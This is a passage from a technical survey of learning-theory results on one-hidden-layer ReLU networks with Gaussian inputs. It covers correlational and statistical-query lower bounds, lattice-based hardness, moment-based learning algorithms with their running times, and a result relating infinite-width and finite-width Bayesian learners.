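This function has the same sign as x₁x₂, and its size is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|.

For any s, reversing the sign of one of the s coordinates a teacher is built from reverses the sign of its output, while reversing the sign of any other coordinate leaves the output unchanged. If two teachers are built from different sets of s coordinates, some coordinate belongs to the first set but not the second, and reversing its sign reverses the sign of the product of the two outputs. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to have either sign, so this product averages to zero, which means the two teachers are orthogonal.

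Suppose there are N such teachers, scaled so that their squared outputs average one, and a query function q whose square averages at most one. By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations of q with the teachers sum to at most one, so at most 1/τ² teachers can have a correlation larger than τ with q. For the others, zero is an acceptable answer. If the algorithm keeps receiving zeros, each query excludes at most 1/τ² teachers, so it needs about τ²N queries to find the right one. Until then it can't produce a good student, because no function is close to two orthogonal teachers.

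Each query takes about 1/τ² examples, so the number of queries times the number of examples per query must be at least about N. In 100 dimensions, N is 3.9 million for s = 4 and 1.7 × 10¹³ for s = 10. N grows like dˢ for fixed s, and s is log₂ k. Goel and colleagues' lower bound therefore has the form d^(c log k) for some constant c > 0, which exceeds every polynomial in d once k grows as a power of d.

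In one of their experiments, the teacher had 256 ReLU neurons and 14 input dimensions. A student with 1,280 neurons fitted 6,000 training examples almost perfectly but had a high test error. This is consistent with the bound but is weak evidence for it, because one could find the right teacher by trying all 3,003 ways to choose eight of the 14 coordinates.

### A cost that grows exponentially with the teacher's width

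The teachers in this family are hard to find because they have no Hermite part below degree s, but removing the lower parts takes 2ˢ neurons. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) removes every part below degree j with only 2j neurons in a plane, as in the alternating-sign teacher described in the section on training time. It then places this plane at random in d-dimensional space.

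| Lowest remaining degree | Neurons, one per sign pattern | Neurons in a plane |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

Two such teachers are nearly orthogonal if their planes are nearly orthogonal. Let c be the largest inner product between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in the other. Since neither teacher has a component below degree j, their correlation is at most of order cʲ. For random planes, c is typically of order 1/√d, so for d = 10,000 and j = 10 the correlation is around 10⁻²⁰.

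Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, even to reach a constant error, a correlational algorithm needs either a tolerance below d^(−ck), for some constant c > 0, or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. Simulating a query that precise takes a number of examples that grows like d to a power proportional to k. Every correlational method therefore faces a difficulty similar to the long search that mean-field calculations predict for these teachers.

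The bound allows a polynomial guarantee for teachers of fixed width. With k = 8 neurons, for example, d^(ck) is d^(8c), a fixed power of d. But the bound implies that no single power of d works for every k, which rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in both d and k.

### What the squared labels reveal

These lower bounds apply to only one type of algorithm, and an algorithm that can square the labels learns both hard families easily. For the teachers with one neuron per sign pattern, scaled as before, the average of y²(xᵢ² − 1) is 2/s if coordinate i is one of the s chosen coordinates and zero otherwise. The algorithm can therefore identify the chosen coordinates with d queries. For the teachers in a random plane, the matrix E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] is a positive multiple of the projection onto the plane, so its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the plane.

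This works because a ReLU network without biases doubles its output when the input doubles. Larger inputs therefore have larger squared labels, and for every such teacher

E[y²(‖x‖² − d)] = 2E[y²]

The squared labels must then depend on the input's length along at least one of the teacher's directions. This calculation doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can find the remaining directions as easily.

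Goel and colleagues also proved a bound for all statistical queries, but for a different problem, in which each label is randomly +1 or −1 with probabilities that depend on the network's output. Squaring such a label always gives 1, which removes this shortcut.

### Teachers that are hard for every efficient algorithm

No one can currently rule out every polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem without an unproved assumption. The assumption used here is about lattices. A lattice consists of all the integer combinations of d basis vectors, and GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether its shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a length t or at least αt long. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) assumes that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can solve GapSVP for every lattice when α is a polynomial in d.

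An earlier result connects GapSVP to a problem called continuous learning with errors. One receives Gaussian inputs x and numbers z, and has to decide whether z is random or was generated by the rule

z = γ(w·x) + noise, modulo 1

for a hidden unit vector w. "Modulo 1" means that only the position within each unit interval remains. When γ is at least 2√d, a small error in one's guess for w changes z completely.

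This becomes a learning problem if the label for x is a triangular wave with period one, applied to z. The label is a rapidly oscillating function of w·x plus a little noise. A ReLU network can reproduce the wave exactly over any bounded range, using roughly one neuron with a bias for each corner. In 100 dimensions with γ = 20, the wave has 160 periods as w·x runs from −4 to 4, which takes about 320 neurons. If a learning algorithm predicts fresh labels better than a constant guess, then z was not random, because random z would give labels that no algorithm could predict from x.

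Li, Zadik and Zampetakis proved that if the allowed teacher width grows faster than √(d log d), an efficient learning algorithm would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP. This holds even if the learning algorithm beats the best constant guess by only one over a polynomial in d, and even if the Gaussian noise in the labels has variance as small as any chosen inverse power of d. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) had proved a similar result for noise chosen by an adversary, leaving open whether the difficulty came from the adversary.

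All the neurons in this hard teacher lie along a single line through the origin. The function is hard to learn because it oscillates fast, which requires many neurons, as well as biases and output weights of both signs. The proof therefore does not apply to teachers of fixed width.

In 2024, Li and colleagues described the lattice assumption as widely believed. It is a worst-case assumption, so it requires only some lattices to be hard, not typical ones. A fast algorithm for GapSVP would remove the support for this hardness result but would not necessarily give a way to learn the teachers. The correlational lower bounds do not depend on any such assumption.

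### Algorithms designed for small teachers

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for teachers of fixed width without biases, but they do not train a student by gradient descent. Most start by estimating moments, which are averages of the label times Hermite polynomials of the input.

With positive output weights, the second moment is enough to find the teacher's directions approximately. For neurons of length one, it is

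E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = (b₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + b_kv_kv_kᵀ)/√(2π)

Positive terms cannot cancel, so the leading eigenvectors of this matrix approximately span the directions that matter. Diakonikolas and colleagues compute these eigenvectors and search a fine grid of small networks within their span. The search is slow when k is large, but its running time no longer grows with d.

With mixed signs, the second moment can be zero. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, use moments of higher degree ℓ, which they reduce to matrices with the help of a random vector g:

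M_ℓ = b₁(v₁·g)^(ℓ−2) v₁v₁ᵀ + … + b_k(v_k·g)^(ℓ−2) v_kv_kᵀ

Degrees up to a multiple of k provide enough information to learn the teacher. The main difficulty is separating two neurons with nearly the same direction. The algorithm treats such neurons as one when the distance between them is below a threshold, which varies between neurons. It was the first algorithm to learn every teacher of constant width in polynomial time.

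Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, reduced the running time by looking for a subspace outside which all the moments up to a degree of order k are small. They proved that the higher moments also contribute little outside it. A simpler version of the problem shows why. Suppose M_t = b₁z₁ᵗ + … + b_kz_kᵗ for k fixed numbers zᵢ of size at most one. The first k values of M_t determine all the later ones, and if the first k are tiny, the later ones can grow only by a limited factor. After finding the subspace, the algorithm fits a polynomial on it.

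*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first algorithm for positive output weights that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. An earlier algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane was polynomial in d and k but exponential in a power of 1/ε. The new algorithm first subtracts the teacher's linear part, which leaves a sum of absolute values. It then forms matrices like M_ℓ at high degree, where the factor (vᵢ·g)^(ℓ−2) greatly magnifies any neuron that happens to align better with g than the rest. The leading eigenvector then points roughly along that neuron or a cluster of nearby ones.

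The algorithm draws g at random many times to produce a list of candidate directions. It repeatedly refines the candidates, tests them against the data and discards duplicates, then fits the output weights by solving a convex problem. Directly estimating moments of such high degree would take more than polynomially many examples, but using complex random vectors keeps the estimation errors small enough to avoid this. The resulting student is a linear function plus at most k absolute values. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) proves essentially the same result and adds a guarantee for labels whose average does not exactly match any positive ReLU network.

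In the table, O(k) means at most a constant multiple of k. The running time listed for Chen and Narayanan's algorithm is from Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026).

| Algorithm | Output weights | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | Positive | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |
| Chen and colleagues | Either sign | (d/ε)^h, with h = k^O(log² k) |
| Chen and Narayanan | Either sign | (dk/ε)^O(k²) |
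| Diakonikolas and Kane | Either sign | (dk/ε)^O(k) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) | Positive | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |
| Zheng | Positive | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for fixed k can still be impractical. If the constant in Diakonikolas and Kane's exponent were one, their formula with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 would give 2.7 × 10¹⁰ for three neurons and 10⁴⁰ for ten. The 2020 lower bound implies that their exponent is close to the best possible for correlational methods.

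### Which gaps belong to gradient descent

Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm learns teachers with a fixed number of ReLU neurons and no biases in polynomial time, whatever the signs of the output weights. It uses only correlational queries, the same kind of information that gradient descent uses, so the known lower bounds don't prevent gradient descent from learning these teachers in polynomial time. There is still no proof that it does, and no example where a wide student fails. Such an example may exist, because gradient descent might reach a spurious minimum even if the gradients contain enough information to learn the teacher.

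The same is true of teachers with positive output weights, even when k grows with d, because the 2026 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues can also run on correlational queries. Before that result, it was unclear whether any method for these teachers could be polynomial in both k and 1/ε.

When teachers have mixed signs and growing width, no analysis can show that gradient descent with fresh, polynomially large batches learns all of them in polynomial time. Whether any other algorithm can is still an open question for teachers without biases. If the teachers have biases and the labels are slightly noisy, the lattice assumption implies that no algorithm can.

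Glasgow and Bruna cite Goel and colleagues' query bound as a negative result that any extension of mean-field guarantees to finite networks has to avoid. If the infinite network's loss fell fast enough on all the hard teachers, and the other conditions of Glasgow and Bruna's theorem held, gradient descent on a polynomial-width network would learn them too. The bound rules this out when training doesn't reuse examples. So for some of these teachers, either the infinite network learns slowly or a finite network needs more than polynomial width to follow it.

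### Is infinite width itself the obstacle?

An infinite network can learn some teachers sooner than any polynomial-width network by amplifying rare neurons. However, *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that for a Bayesian learner, any target an infinite network can learn is also learnable by some realistic network, if we count only the examples the learner needs.

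A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability distribution over all possible weights, here a Gaussian. It then multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−NβL̂), where N is the width, L̂ is the training loss and β controls how much the data count. Normalising the result gives the posterior, and a trained network is a random draw from it. With the mean-field scaling, noisy gradient training at a temperature proportional to 1/β would eventually settle into the same posterior.

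Vaintrob and Hänni consider one target for each input dimension d, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that three conditions are equivalent: the infinitely wide learner's expected population loss goes to zero with polynomially many examples, the same is true of a learner of some polynomial width, and some polynomial-width network with weights of polynomial size approximates the target with vanishing error. A polynomial-width teacher with such weights satisfies the third condition, so both the infinitely wide learner and a learner of some polynomial width can learn it from polynomially many examples.

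The proof relies on the probability that a random network fits the target to within loss ε. At width N, this probability falls roughly like exp(−sN), where s is called the reduced entropy. If a small network fits the target, a wide network can fit it too, using many slightly perturbed copies of each of the small network's neurons. Suppose each copy must match about 100 weights, each with probability about 0.01. The probability is then about 10⁻²⁰⁰ per neuron, which corresponds to a reduced entropy of about 460. For a target that a polynomial-width network can fit, s grows only polynomially with d, and so does the number of examples needed.

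The proof of the converse starts with an infinite network of low reduced entropy and extracts a small one. It samples polynomially many neurons and keeps their behaviour in the few directions where the data have strongly influenced the neurons. In the remaining directions it replaces their values with fresh random ones from the prior, which hardly affects the output. The resulting network agrees closely with the infinite one on all 2ᵈ inputs.

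The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over vectors with entries of ±1, that the number of layers is fixed, and that the activation is bounded, which excludes ReLU. The exponents in the polynomial bounds depend on the number of layers. The proof also assumes the standard mean-field description of the posterior.

The result does not cover gradient descent or how long any algorithm takes to sample from the posterior. In the example, a random network of 1,000 neurons would fit the target with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so drawing networks until one fits is infeasible. Noisy training can also take exponentially long to converge.

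A target that can be learned from relatively few examples may still take a great deal of computation to learn. One such target is the product of 50 unknown entries of an input with 100 entries, each ±1. A small network can compute this product, so the theorem covers such targets, and the number of examples grows only polynomially with d. But there are about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50 entries, and their products are mutually orthogonal. By the counting argument for correlational queries, the number of queries multiplied by the number of examples per query would have to be about 10²⁹ for gradient descent with fresh batches, whatever the student's width.
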